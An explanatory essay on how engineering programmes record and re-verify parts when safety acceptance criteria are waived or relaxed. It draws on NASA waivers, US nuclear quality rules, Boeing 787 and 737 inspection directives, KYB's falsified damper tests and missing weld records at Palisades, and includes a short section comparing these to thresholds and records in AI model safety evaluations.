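# Records and re-checking owed when safety acceptance criteria are relaxed during development

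## What it means to waive an acceptance criterion, and what evidence a check leaves behind

An acceptance criterion is the stated limit that a part, a system or an AI model must meet to be accepted. In engineering it is often a number, such as the longest crack an inspector may leave in a weld or the lowest pressure a tank must hold. Programmes that run for years tend to revise some of these numbers. Engineers relax a limit during production because they find that it was stricter than the part needed, that the factory cannot meet it at a bearable cost, or that a new instrument shows flaws nobody could see when they wrote the limit. Parts made before and after the change can then end up in the same machine.

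When an acceptance criterion is relaxed, someone has to decide what to record about the change and which accepted parts to check again (re-verification). How hard this is depends on what records the earlier checks left. An engineer who has the old measurements can compare them with any new limit without re-inspecting the parts. If the inspectors recorded only that the parts were accepted, she may have to re-inspect parts that are now under paint, under concrete or in orbit. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they change a safety test partway through, or change the test result at which they have committed to act.

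It also matters how a limit was set. Weld limits may be workmanship standards, which reflect what a competent welder with sound equipment can produce, or fitness-for-service standards, which reflect the size of flaw the part can carry without failing. An engineer can often relax a workmanship limit considerably before the part comes near failure, but she knows how far only if someone has done a fitness-for-service analysis, which is not always the case. *Applying Ultrasonic Testing in Lieu of Radiography for Volumetric Examination of Carbon Steel Piping* (2015), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the lack of robust acceptance criteria for newly made welds among the open problems and identifies the choice between these two kinds of standard as the unsettled point.

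### When a part misses the limit

A nonconformance is a failure to meet a requirement, including a requirement to keep records. If a procedure requires a factory to keep the X-ray film of each weld and a film is missing, that is a nonconformance even if the weld is sound.

Engineers usually have four choices with a nonconforming item. They can reject it, and scrap it or return it to the supplier. They can rework it so that it fully matches the drawing. For example, a welder grinds out the flaw and welds the joint again, and an inspector checks the result against the original limit. They can repair it so that it is fit for use but still doesn't match the drawing, for instance by adding a reinforcing plate over the flaw. Or they can use it as it is, with a written justification of why the flaw does no harm.

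Successful rework leaves no exception behind. Repair and use-as-is do, because the item goes into service while still short of a requirement, and an engineer who wonders about it ten years later has little but the paper to go on. A single use-as-is decision also leaves the limit alone. It concerns this weld, with this flaw, in this place. (A factory that signs the same justification for the thirtieth time has in practice adopted a new limit, whatever number still stands on the drawing.)

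### Waivers, deviations and changed limits

NASA's management rules for space flight programmes distinguish deviations from waivers by when they are granted. Both are "a documented authorization releasing a program or project from meeting a requirement". NASA grants a deviation before it has placed the requirement "under configuration control at the level the requirement will be implemented", and a waiver after that point. Configuration control is the formal process through which an organisation approves and tracks changes to an agreed set of documents. Permission granted halfway through a production run to exceed a limit is therefore a waiver, because the limit is already in force where the team works.

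In NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), the agency's safety office asks programmes to request waivers as early as practical, and warns that a late request may mean undoing or cancelling finished work. A waiver needs the approval of a technical authority, a person outside the programme's management and with separate funding, who bases the decision on a file that sets out the reasons and the added risk. A team may reword one of the safety office's requirements without a waiver if the new version fully meets the intent of the old one and adds no risk, though it must still document the change and get it approved. A looser flaw limit would have trouble passing that test unless someone could show that the extra millimetres add no risk.

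Permissions also differ in how much they cover. A NASA waiver releases a whole programme or project from a requirement. The safety office also has a fleet waiver, which covers many products of one design, possibly across several programmes, such as every launch vehicle of the Delta II 7925 type. Even a fleet waiver leaves the requirement unchanged. NASA's management rules provide a change request for altering the requirement itself, and the change applies to all programmes and projects "for all time". NASA's *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021), a procedure for one of its centres, makes the same distinction for the performance limits that a project owns and manages itself. It lists changes, deviations and waivers to those limits separately, and the project must document and approve all three.

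Whether a criterion is waived or changed can affect what records are kept. Under a waiver, the old limit remains in force, so every item beyond it is an exception, and somebody should be able to identify those items. If the criterion is changed instead, the same items conform, and nobody has an obvious reason to keep a list of them, even though the steel and any risk it carries are the same.

A since-replaced edition of NASA's software engineering handbook said the agency does not waive software requirements permanently, because engineers reuse software on later missions or give it a more critical role on the current one. The handbook told projects to archive approved waivers where people could retrieve them, because as a project goes through its reviews, people find it hard to recall why they allowed an exception.

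### Raw data, measurements and verdicts

A check produces information in stages, and an organisation can stop keeping that information at any stage. In an ultrasonic inspection, for example, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and picks up the echoes, which are the raw data. The inspector uses them to measure a flaw, say 2.4 mm long, then compares the measurement with the limit and writes "accepted".

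Each of these records holds less information than the one before. A second inspector who has the echoes can measure the flaw again by a different method. If she has only the 2.4 mm figure, she can't check the measurement, but she can compare it with any limit. If she has only the word "accepted", she can conclude that her colleague found nothing above that day's limit, but only if she knows what the limit was.

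The British medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives drug makers and laboratories a definition of raw data in its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018). Raw data are the first capture of information, on paper or in electronic form, and they must permit a full reconstruction of the activity. In the MHRA's example, the figure 3.5 has no meaning without metadata showing that it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, along with the analyst's name and the date. The guidance treats these metadata as part of the original record. By that standard, an entry of "accepted" is incomplete without the limit in force, the procedure and the inspector's name.

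Under the same MHRA guidance, data captured in a form that allows new analysis, such as an electronic file, should stay in that form, and a printout does not count as raw data. A printout does count if it comes from a simple balance that can only print a weight. The MHRA did not write this rule for welds, but it applies to them well enough, so a screenshot of an ultrasonic scan should not replace the original scan data. MHRA inspectors also point to stand-alone instruments on which someone could repeat a test until the desired result appears, with little chance of detection. A file that holds only passing results would not show whether this had happened.

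### Checks that someone can read again

Nondestructive evaluation (NDE) is inspection for flaws that leaves the part usable, and its methods differ greatly in how much of a record they produce. Manual ultrasonic inspection tends to produce the least. In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, Sanquist and Harrison (2021) describe how the examiner moves the probe by hand and interprets the signal as it arrives. He may first sweep the whole area, note large deflections in the on-screen waveform that the shape of the weld or pipe cannot explain, and then return to those spots with other probe angles. He may take measurements, photographs and notes, and store images of the waveform if the instrument allows it.

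So a manual check can leave more than a verdict, but the extra material is mostly about places the examiner already found suspicious. The file may well contain only his conclusion about the rest of the weld, which is where any flaw he overlooked would be.

Radiography, by contrast, produces an image of the weld and its flaws before anyone interprets it, and the NRC describes that image as the permanent evidence of the examination. When the nuclear industry asked to replace radiographs of new welds with ultrasonic tests, which are cheaper and don't expose workers to radiation, NRC staff noted in a presentation of their concerns that radiography provides a permanent record, and asked what format and content an ultrasonic record would need. The 2015 study had found an advanced ultrasonic technique much better than standard radiography at detecting flat, crack-like flaws, although it missed some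 very small rounded ones. An organisation may therefore have to choose between better detection and a better record, depending on how it runs the ultrasonic test.

Encoded ultrasonic inspection removes much of the conflict. A motorised drive moves the probe and an encoder logs its position, so each echo can be matched to a place on the component. Analysts interpret the data afterwards, away from the pipe. They can view the weld from above, from the side, or as if the pipe were unrolled into a flat strip, and they can check the raw waveform at any point. They can also change the display settings and look again, which is impossible with a signal that was shown on a screen in 2012 but not recorded.

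At two American nuclear plants, the inspection verdicts on file were wrong, but the recorded scans were good enough to correct them. At Shearon Harris, analysts missed an indication (a signal that may or may not be a flaw) of 0.26 inches, about 6.6 mm, in 2012, and a review of the data found it in May 2013. At Palisades, staff found a leak at the top of the reactor vessel in November 2018, and the old scans revealed a crack that had been growing for years. Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues (2022), in *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination*, count eight inspections over 11 years in which examiners missed it. The signal was in the recorded data, but the analysts took it for an effect of the component's shape, and they did not see how much the crack had grown because they compared each scan only with the previous one. Consistent with these cases, an expert panel whose findings the NRC published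 reported that reviewers of encoded data had identified indications that manual examiners without encoding had missed.

Still, a second reading can also be wrong. Sanquist and Harrison found no research on how reliably people analyse encoded scans, so they turned to radiology for a comparison. They cite an early study in which doctors who looked at the same chest X-rays twice disagreed with themselves in 20% of cases. The data may also have been poor from the start. Sanquist and colleagues point out that if the probe briefly loses contact with the metal, a flaw at that spot may never enter the data. No later reader could then find it there.

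### A worked example

In an invented example, a factory builds 100 identical pressure vessels, each with one critical weld, and the limit on flaw length is 3 mm. After unit 40, the engineers relax the limit to 5 mm. Units 41 to 100 are checked against the new limit, and every vessel passes.

Relaxing the limit from 3 mm to 5 mm does not by itself cast doubt on units 1 to 40, because a weld with no flaw above 3 mm meets both limits. The risk is in the later 60 vessels. If a new analysis two years later showed that flaws of 4 or 5 mm can grow into leaks, and that the 3 mm limit was right after all, someone would need to find out which vessels are affected.

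If the inspectors recorded only "accepted", nobody can tell which of units 41 to 100 have flaws larger than 3 mm. Any flaw is at most 5 mm, but the file does not separate the 1 mm flaws from the 4.8 mm ones. The engineers must inspect all 60 vessels again or justify not doing so. If the inspectors recorded the flaw sizes, someone can sort the list in a minute. They might find that 52 vessels are at or under 3 mm and eight are above it, so the factory has only those eight to deal with.

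If the new analysis instead puts the safe limit at 2 mm, the verdicts on units 1 to 40 are of no use either, because a vessel accepted at 3 mm could have a 2.5 mm flaw. Without recorded flaw sizes, all 100 vessels are in question. An acceptance without a recorded size shows that a vessel met the limit the inspector applied and any looser one, but not whether it meets a stricter one.

Recorded sizes are only as accurate as the measurements behind them. If the probe was out of adjustment and made every flaw look 1 mm shorter than it was, a vessel recorded at 2.4 mm has a flaw of 3.4 mm, and the sorted list is wrong. An engineer can correct the list if the error is known, but needs the raw scans if it is only suspected. Even the raw scans won't help if the probe never sent its sound where it should have. Something like this happened at the North Anna nuclear plant, where manual examiners missed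 five large flaws in one weld. Sanquist and colleagues recount that later modelling put the angle at which the sound met the pipe's inner wall at 30 degrees, while the plant's procedure specified 40.

The paperwork in this example also depends on whether the engineers obtained a waiver or changed the criterion. Under a waiver, 3 mm is still the requirement, and the eight vessels are permitted exceptions that the factory cannot identify without the sizes. If the engineers changed the criterion, there were no exceptions until the new analysis arrived.

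### The counterparts in AI

AI developers have corresponding terms for most of these. An evaluation is a set of tasks or questions that a developer or outside tester gives a model to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. The transcript is the full record of what the tester gave the model, what the model wrote and what it did. A scorer gives the transcript a mark, and may be a human reader, another AI model, or a program that compares the answer with a key. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) that the developer can run again. In developers' published safety policies, a threshold is the capability or risk level at which the developer has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release.

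The same three stages of evidence apply here. Transcripts are the raw data, marks are the derived measurement, and "below the threshold" is the verdict. A developer who keeps the transcripts may be able to apply a new marking rule to them (re-scoring), and one who keeps the checkpoint may be able to repeat the whole test (a re-run), though both have limits.

A second weld inspector with a good instrument should find the same 2.4 mm flaw as the first, but an AI evaluation usually estimates a capability rather than inspecting a finished part. Suppose a model solves 60 of 200 hacking tasks. That 30% success rate depends on the tasks, instructions, tools and time allowed as well as on the model. Chance in the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 200), so the model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly lie between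 24% and 36%. That range doesn't account for the testers' skill. The same checkpoint might reach 45% with better instructions, so a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, just as a manual examiner may report a clean weld because it has no flaw or because the examiner missed one.

Developers often state a threshold in words, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a weapon, and then pick a test score as a sign that a model may be close to it. They can relax the criterion by changing the threshold, the score, the test's tasks, or the scoring rules. Any of these changes can mean that a result that would have called for action no longer does, and the last two can look like routine test maintenance.

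The production run has no exact counterpart either. Copies of a checkpoint are identical, so one evaluation covers them all. But further training produces a different checkpoint, so if a developer evaluates a model, trains it more and then releases it, the evaluation did not test the released version.

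## The view that an acceptance without evidence must be repeated

People who take the strict view hold that an acceptance is only as good as the evidence someone can still produce for it. If the evidence is lost or never existed, they treat the part as unchecked, even if it is very probably sound. They argue that an airline, a regulator or a later owner did not see the inspection and cannot consult the inspector's memory, and so has no grounds for relying on his verdict.

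Another argument for this view is that it removes an incentive to lose bad results. If a factory had to scrap a part when its test result was bad but could keep the part in service when the result was missing, an inspector with a bad result would do better to lose it. If the factory had to scrap the part in either case, he would gain nothing by losing the result, and his employer would have a reason to pay for a decent archive.

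On the strict view, a programme that relaxes a limit it may later restore must first save the measurements or plan to inspect the parts again, because a record marked only "accepted" cannot show that a part meets the tighter limit.

### What the US nuclear rules require

US nuclear regulations come close to making this view law. Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50 Appendix B) sets out eighteen quality assurance criteria for the equipment that prevents or limits accidents at a nuclear plant. The criteria bind licence applicants and holders, which pass them on to suppliers by contract.

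Criterion XVII requires a licensee to keep enough records to furnish evidence of the activities that affect quality, and to be able to identify and retrieve them. Each inspection or test record must identify at least the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable, and any action taken on deficiencies. The rule lists results and acceptability separately, so a file containing only "accepted" looks incomplete, although for a purely visual check the result may be little more than that word. The licensee sets the retention period, subject to other regulations.

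Criterion XV requires the licensee to identify, document and segregate nonconforming items so that nobody installs them by mistake, and then to accept, reject, repair or rework them under a documented procedure. Criterion XVI requires the licensee to promptly correct conditions adverse to quality. If a condition is significant, the licensee must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and report the cause and the action to management.

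The link between a missing record and a nonconforming part comes from NQA-1, the nuclear quality standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, not from these three criteria. NQA-1 defines nonconformance to include a deficiency in documentation that leaves an item's quality "unacceptable or indeterminate". The strict view depends mostly on the word "indeterminate". A weld with a lost radiograph goes into the same process as a weld with a crack because in both cases the licensee cannot show that the weld meets its requirement. Criterion VII is stricter still about purchased equipment, requiring documentary evidence that it conforms to be at the plant before anyone installs or uses it.

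Still, Criterion XV lists "accept" among its options. A licensee may review an item with a missing record and accept it without a new inspection, if its procedures allow this and the licensee documents the decision. So under Appendix B the licensee must address the missing record, but that does not always require repeating the check.

### The 787 fuel-tank sealant

In November 2025 Boeing issued a bulletin on how to inspect sealant inside the wings of certain 787s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, proposed making the work compulsory in the Federal Register (2026) on 24 February. The FAA described a report that some sealant in the centre wing fuel tank "did not receive required visual and adhesion inspections" during production.

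The FAA reasoned that without the inspections there was a risk of defects, and that a defect could let an ignition source develop inside the tank, which could then explode in a lightning strike. It called this an "unsafe condition", its ground for issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order about aircraft already in service. The FAA cited no defective seal, so it was treating a missing inspection as a safety problem in itself, which is close to the strict view.

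The remedy is essentially to do the factory check late. Mechanics must examine the sealant for defects and surface depressions in the left, right and centre side-of-body areas, where the wing meets the fuselage, and test whether it adheres. If the sealant fails, the airline must have it repaired by an approved method. The FAA estimated that the work would take 34 hours per aircraft, which at $85 an hour comes to $2,890, or $173,400 for the 60 aircraft on the US register. The total excludes repairs because the FAA had no reliable data on their cost. The FAA also noted Boeing's statement that the warranty might cover some or all of the expense.

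The final directive followed on 2 November 2026, effective 7 December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, an article for the aviation site AVweb, reports the same number of aircraft, hours and dollars as the proposal. The FAA made modest changes. At Boeing's request it allowed repairs under specified airworthiness limitations, and after a question from American Airlines it clarified where mechanics must test adhesion.

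Accounts of what went wrong differ, however. According to the proposal, the inspections did not happen. Ryan writes that the FAA had determined they "could not be verified" and that Boeing lacked documents to confirm them, although the line under his headline refers to "missed production checks". UA.News' *FAA orders inspections of 60 Boeing 787s over fuel tank risk* (2026), which relays a report by the trade outlet AeroTime, states that either the checks were not completed or nobody could confirm them. According to The Thaiger's *FAA orders Boeing 787 fuel tank inspections worldwide* (2026), some checks may not have been completed and some paperwork may also be missing.

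Whether an inspector skipped the check or did it and failed to file the result would matter a good deal to anyone assigning blame. In the first case nobody has ever examined that sealant, while in the second somebody examined it and passed it. "Could not be verified" is consistent with either explanation, or with a mixture of the two across the fleet, so the reports on the final directive neither confirm nor contradict the proposal's plainer statement that the checks were missed. Ryan adds that the FAA confirmed Boeing is performing the inspections on aircraft outside the directive's scope, which is also consistent with both.

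The airlines have to do the same work whether the inspection was undocumented or skipped. The proposal and the reports of the final directive describe the same inspection, adhesion test and 34 hours of work. Someone who takes the strict view would expect this, because the FAA can't rely on an undocumented inspection any more than on a skipped one.

But the FAA did not ground the aircraft. Boeing issued its bulletin more than a year before the directive's effective date, and the directive allows operators further time to comply. The Thaiger points out that 60 is not the worldwide total. According to a November 2026 report on RYT9, a Thai news site, Thai Airways said that four of its 787s fell under the order and that all four were flying normally. An aircraft can therefore count as unverified, and even as having an unsafe condition, while still carrying passengers. The deadline for repeating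 the check is a separate decision, which depends on how likely a defect is and how quickly it could do harm.

### When nobody can repeat the original check

Mechanics can still get to the sealant, but a second 787 problem from the same year was harder to reach. When workers join two large pieces of an aircraft, they fill gaps between them with thin spacers called shims. If they leave too large a gap, the fasteners have to pull the parts together, and the joint stays under stress.

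Boeing investigated the lower side-of-body splice plates, which join parts of the wing structure, and concluded that shim gaps there may have exceeded engineering allowances. The resulting stress could start fatigue cracks at the fastener holes. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) requires airlines to repeatedly inspect the area for cracks by ultrasound and to repeat detailed inspections of certain splice plates. The directive, numbered 2026-17-02, takes effect on 1 October. The FAA counts 17 affected aircraft on the US register. Each round of inspections takes up to 286 hours and costs up to $24,310 per aircraft, more than eight times the cost of the sealant check, or up to $413,270 for all 17.

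Under this directive, inspectors look for the cracks that an excessive gap would cause. They do not measure the gap again, presumably because that would mean taking the joint apart. Finding no cracks on one day does not establish that the gap was within its allowance, so the next inspection is still due. Boeing could in principle identify the aircraft with excessive gaps if it had a reliable measurement for every affected joint, but the statement that gaps "may" have exceeded the allowance suggests that it does not have those measurements.

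FlightGlobal's *FAA proposes requiring airlines inspect 787s for fatigue caused by ‘shim gaps’*, an article on the draft of this directive, quotes the FAA's judgement that Boeing's existing inspection programme was "not adequate" to give a sufficient probability of finding such cracks before failure. Boeing supported making the inspections compulsory and said it had corrected the cause in production.

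The inspections also add to the record-keeping, because the deadline for each comes from an equation that combines flight hours with the number of flights. American Airlines objected that its tracking system cannot handle such equations, so staff would have to track the inspections by hand for the life of each aircraft or work to a more cautious fixed limit. The FAA refused its request for a simpler rule because damage to these plates depends on the length of the flights, and because a simple limit would put many aircraft out of compliance at once.

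An earlier 787 episode bears more directly on relaxed limits. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing reworked dozens of undelivered 787s because gaps between fuselage sections exceeded specifications that the FAA had approved. Boeing maintained that the gaps did not endanger flight, and one of its engineers cited a full-scale test of 165,000 simulated flights that had produced no fatigue findings in the composite structure. On the strict view, Boeing was still right to fix the jets. Even if a manufacturer believes, perhaps correctly, that a limit is tighter than it needs to be, the part has to meet that limit until someone with authority changes it.

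### When a gap in the records is a sign of bad work

The argument so far would hold even if records went missing purely by chance, but often they don't. People who are rushed, badly trained or hiding something do worse work and keep worse records, so a missing record can be evidence about the part itself.

In an invented example, a factory makes 95% of its joints carefully and 5% in a hurry. Careful joints have a flaw 1% of the time and lack a record 1% of the time. Hurried joints have a flaw 20% of the time and lack a record half the time. About 1.5% of the joints with a record have a flaw, compared with nearly 15% of those without a record. If a fire had instead destroyed a random part of the archive, just under 2% of the joints with burnt records would have a flaw, the same rate as for all the factory's joints.

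The Boeing 737 door plug is the best-known recent case of the first kind. On 5 January 2024 the plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The cabin lost pressure, and several people had minor injuries. In its 2025 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, traced the accident to work at Boeing's factory in September 2023. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it. They removed the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards, and nobody put them back.

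Boeing's procedure required a removal record for that work, but nobody created one. The record would have prompted someone to document the reinstallation and a quality inspector to check it. Without it, the plug went through the rest of production as though no one had touched it. Investigators learned about the bolts partly from a photograph that happened to show the closed plug with no bolts in the visible places. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the parts removal process consistently. It also criticised the FAA's surveillance of the company.

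This case goes further than the sealant case because the record was part of the control. A missing form would have harmed nobody if the four bolts had been in place. But the form would also have prompted an inspection, so failing to create it removed both the evidence and the check. Searching the archive for incomplete removal records would not have found the problem, because no record had been created. The FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug until operators had inspected them, whatever their production files contained. Alaska and United both reported loose hardware on some of their aircraft.

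In October 2018 KYB, a Japanese maker of hydraulic equipment, disclosed that it and a subsidiary had falsified test data for oil dampers, which absorb some of a building's movement in an earthquake. The force each damper produces on a test machine has to fall within a set range around its design value. The government approval for one main type sets this range at 15% either way. When a damper missed the range, inspectors had sometimes changed the figures to avoid taking it apart and adjusting it. KYB's first announcement covered 986 buildings in which it had confirmed or suspected falsification.

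KYB could not tell whether the results for some dampers had been altered, because the original data were missing. It classed these dampers as suspect and announced that it would in principle replace them along with the ones it knew to be bad. That is stricter than repeating the test, but it is also practical, since a proper test would require removing the damper from the building, and the crew could then simply install a new one. Replacement took years, during which KYB and the government maintained that the affected buildings were not in danger of collapse even in a very strong earthquake. Some of the replaced dampers may well have been fine, and KYB could have left those in place if it had kept the original readings.

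At both Boeing and KYB, the strict response rests on facts about the organisation as well as on the missing records. Boeing's missing form and missing bolts came from the same failure to follow a procedure, and KYB already knew that its inspectors had been changing numbers. Neither case is therefore evidence about records lost innocently. An engineer whose archive had burned, with no sign of bad work, would have to justify the same response by the argument from incentives, or by the fact that she cannot show what she is supposed to show.

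### Cost and damage

Critics of the strict view object that repeat inspections cost money and can harm parts that had nothing wrong with them. The 787 sealant figures seem to answer the objection about cost well. If the loss of an airliner and everyone aboard is valued, for illustration, at $1 billion, then $2,890 is worth spending to lower the chance of an explosion over the aircraft's remaining life by more than about 1 in 346,000. On the same assumption, ten rounds of the splice-plate inspection would have to remove a risk of about 1 in 4,100 to be worth the money. Either expense might be justified, but the splice-plate inspections need much better evidence that the danger is real.

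The real costs would be higher, because the FAA's estimates include only labour, at $85 an hour. They leave out parts, repairs and the revenue an airline loses while the aircraft is in the hangar. Whoever skipped the check or lost the paperwork does not automatically pay, either. Both directives bind the operators, and whether they can recover the money from Boeing depends on the warranty. During the comment period on the splice-plate directive, a campaign group called the Foundation for Aviation Safety asked how the FAA was holding Boeing accountable for its manufacturing defects. The FAA replied only that the question had not requested a change to the directive.

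The sealant figure is low because Boeing could identify the affected aircraft, mechanics can reach the sealant in a finished wing, and one inspection is enough. The check is also still informative years later, because it shows whether the sealant adheres now, which is arguably more useful to know than whether it adhered when the aircraft left the factory.

In some cases, a late check is about as good as the original would have been. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), numbered 2026-01-06, concerns cargo barrier fittings on some 787s that a supplier may have made from the wrong titanium alloy. Airlines can check the fittings with an eddy-current probe, which sets up small electric currents in the metal, or with a handheld X-ray device that identifies the elements in it. Neither method removes material, and an alloy does not turn into a different one in service.

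Where these conditions don't hold, the 787 figures are a poor guide. Exposing a weld under concrete may cost more than making it did. Testing a damper means removing it from its building. An airbag inflator or an explosive bolt works only once, so a full test uses it up. People who want new evidence about such items must test a sample or replace the whole batch.

The objection that repeat inspections can cause damage is harder to answer than the objection about cost. Suppose 1,000 parts were accepted without records and 10 of them have a serious defect. A repeat inspection finds nine of the ten, but getting to the parts introduces an equally serious, unnoticed defect in one of every 200 sound parts. The inspectors remove nine defects and create about five, so the fleet is safer overall. If only one part was defective at the start, they remove at most one defect and still create about five.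 Repeating the check would then make the fleet less safe, even if it cost nothing.

Inspections that involve taking things apart carry a practical risk, because parts may not be put back properly. In 2022 the FAA ordered work on 777 fuel tanks. The following year it told airlines to check, on aircraft that had already had the work, that the caps sealing certain fasteners complied, and to modify them if necessary. The International Federation of Airworthiness quotes the agency as calling these seals "a critical lightning protection feature" and warning about seals that mechanics had not replaced properly. The 737 door plug also came loose after workers opened it to get at something else. Anyone who orders an inspection of this kind therefore needs a record of every part that comes off.

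The objection is therefore strongest against intrusive checks on parts that are probably sound, and weak against a handheld X-ray reading. Even if a repeat inspection would do more harm than good, the old acceptance still lacks evidence, and the engineer has to find some other ground for leaving the part in service.

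## The view that a documented technical case can replace missing evidence

People who take the accommodating view argue that losing a record does not change the part. A weld that was sound the day before an archive burned is still sound the day after, and whether it leaks ten years later depends on the steel, the flaws in it and the load it carries. A factory inspection record is only one kind of evidence about these. An engineer can also measure the weld today, test similar metal, calculate how fast a crack could grow, and look at how the part has behaved in service (NASA has a method for reducing inspections that draws on past results). If all this shows that the part is fit for use, they think the loss of the original certificate matters little.

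Complete records can also be falsified or misread. KYB had test results on file for many of its dampers, but inspectors had changed the figures. At the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, analysts had good scans of a growing crack and misread them for years. An engineer who has to build a case without the record must ask what could be wrong with the part and look for it, while one who finds the old certificate may not look at all. If repeating an inspection means taking something apart, a documented case may be safer because it leaves sound parts undisturbed.

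The view is most convincing when engineers can show that a part passes for every plausible value of the missing number, which they call a bounding analysis. In an answer to the NRC about several nozzles at Palisades, the plant's owner, Holtec, assumed "in the absence of detailed fabrication records" that welders had repaired each weld from the inside, through half the thickness of the wall. Such a repair leaves the metal near the inner surface under tension, which encourages cracking. A nozzle that is acceptable with the repair should also be acceptable without it, so nobody needs to know whether the repair took place. Holtec did not make this assumption for one relief-valve nozzle, where a crew had replaced the adjoining parts in 1995.

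But a bound also needs evidence. Half the wall thickness is the worst case only if the welders never went deeper, and a judgment about what is "plausible" may be very optimistic. The case therefore has to be in writing, so that someone with no stake in the answer can challenge it.

### What the file must hold

An unwritten explanation is hardly better than a lost record, even if it is true. In 2026 workers' lapel monitors at the Palisades nuclear plant showed raised levels of airborne radiation, and staff described the readings as "cross-contaminated". They may have been right, but according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026), the inspectors found no evaluation of the data and no description of the process in the plant's procedures. The NRC treated the lapse as a violation of very low safety significance and imposed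 no penalty.

For US defence programmes, document specification DI-SAFT-80104B lists what a safety report on a waiver or deviation must contain. PPI's *Waiver or Deviation System Safety Report (WDSSR)* (1995), an entry in an online library of engineering standards, gives four items. The report must identify the exact safety requirement, with its source document and paragraph number, and give a detailed technical justification for the exception. It must also analyse the accident potential of the alternative compared with that of the requirement, and assess in words the risk of accepting the waiver.

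A missing record makes it harder to compare accident potential, because the engineer doesn't know whether the part is good or bad. In an invented example, a pressure vessel that meets its flaw limit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking each year, and one that misses the limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The engineers think there is a 2% chance that a vessel without a record misses the limit. Its yearly risk is then 0.02 × 1/1,000 + 0.98 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 34,000, which is about three times the risk of a vessel known to be good. If the chance of a miss is 0.1%, the risk is only about a tenth higher than that of a vessel known to be good. The arithmetic is easy, so any disagreement will be about the 2%, and the technical justification has to support that figure.

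The written risk assessment then has to cover the added risk the organisation is accepting. Sixty such vessels in service for twenty years would have an expected 0.036 leaks in total, compared with 0.012 if all of them met the limit. A reader would also want to know how a leak would affect people nearby.

The item on accident potential in PPI's text has no verb, so it is unclear whether the author must show that the alternative is as safe as the requirement or only has to report how much less safe it is.

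Under NASA's safety-office standard, a project may act on a waiver only when it has both approval and acceptance, which come from different people. The technical authority approves the request by deciding that it falls within agency policy. A management official accepts the change in risk to programmes, hardware and personnel, and takes responsibility for what happens. Other people can give a concurrence, which is a formal opinion with no power to approve the request or accept the risk.

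A manager with a launch date to meet therefore cannot approve the waiver alone, and the technical authority cannot commit a programme to a risk that its management has refused. The two signatures let an investigator find out later who judged the engineering and who accepted the risk. They don't guarantee a good decision, since NASA had a waiver in place for the booster joint that failed on Challenger in 1986.

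### Equal safety, or hardship for little gain

US nuclear regulations specify more precisely how good an alternative must be. Section 50.55a of 10 CFR requires plants to follow codes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and paragraph (z) lets a licensee propose an alternative. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an approval dated 1 May for a repair to the reactor vessel lid, states that the licensee must submit the alternative and obtain authorisation before implementing it, and must establish one of two grounds.

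Under paragraph (z)(1), the licensee must demonstrate that the alternative provides "an acceptable level of quality and safety". The alternative need not equal the code's own method, although showing that it is about as good is the most direct way to meet the test. Cost and inconvenience are irrelevant to this test.

Under paragraph (z)(2), the licensee must show that following the code would be a hardship, or unusually difficult, and would not improve quality and safety enough to make up for it. The licensee can concede that the code's method is slightly better, as long as the gain is too small to justify the hardship. Holtec used this ground in 2025 for a weld on a vent line in the reactor lid. The code required a manual dye penetrant examination, but workers could not work properly in the cramped, highly radioactive space without taking apart some of the structure around it. The NRC agreed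 that the added radiation dose and safety hazards amounted to hardship. Its staff then considered whether Holtec's alternative gave reasonable assurance that the weld would hold and not leak, so Holtec still had to make a technical case.

The hardship ground is poorly suited to lost records. A licensee that had thrown its files away could cite the cost of replacing them as the hardship, and its argument would look stronger the worse its archive was. People on the strict side worry about this incentive to lose evidence. The ground in (z)(1) avoids this weakness, at least as written, because the licensee still has to show that the part is good enough.

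### Three welds at Palisades

The Palisades nuclear plant started up in 1971 and closed in 2022. Holtec bought it to dismantle it, then decided to reopen it, which no owner of a decommissioned US nuclear plant has yet done. The work included three nozzles on the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure not to boil. Their welds contained nickel alloys that can crack in hot reactor water, so Holtec replaced the alloys with stainless steel as a precaution.

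Manufacturers heat steel parts for some hours after welding to relieve internal stress. Too many hours can make the steel weaker or less tough, so test results for a batch of steel are a safe guide to a finished part only if the test pieces had comparable treatment. According to Holtec's *Revised Response to Request for Additional Information Regarding Relief Request 5-14* (2026), the company could not locate the historical records for the three welds, so it could not determine exactly how many hours of heat treatment they had originally received.

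Holtec discussed the problem with the NRC at a public online meeting on 9 February 2026. Michigan Public's *Company can't find documents showing safety of welding at Palisades* (2026) reports that Stephen Callis, a licensing engineer at Holtec, told the meeting that staff were still looking for the certified material test reports. These documents give the metal's characteristics, and federal rules require the plant to keep them. If the search failed, Holtec would ask for relief from the requirement and test comparable metal of the same age from elsewhere in the plant or from other nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *Summary of the February 9, 2026, Virtual Public Pre-Submittal Meeting* (2026), the plan for tests and analysis came from Framatome, a French reactor company, and the meeting also covered the repairs so far and the weld inspection results.

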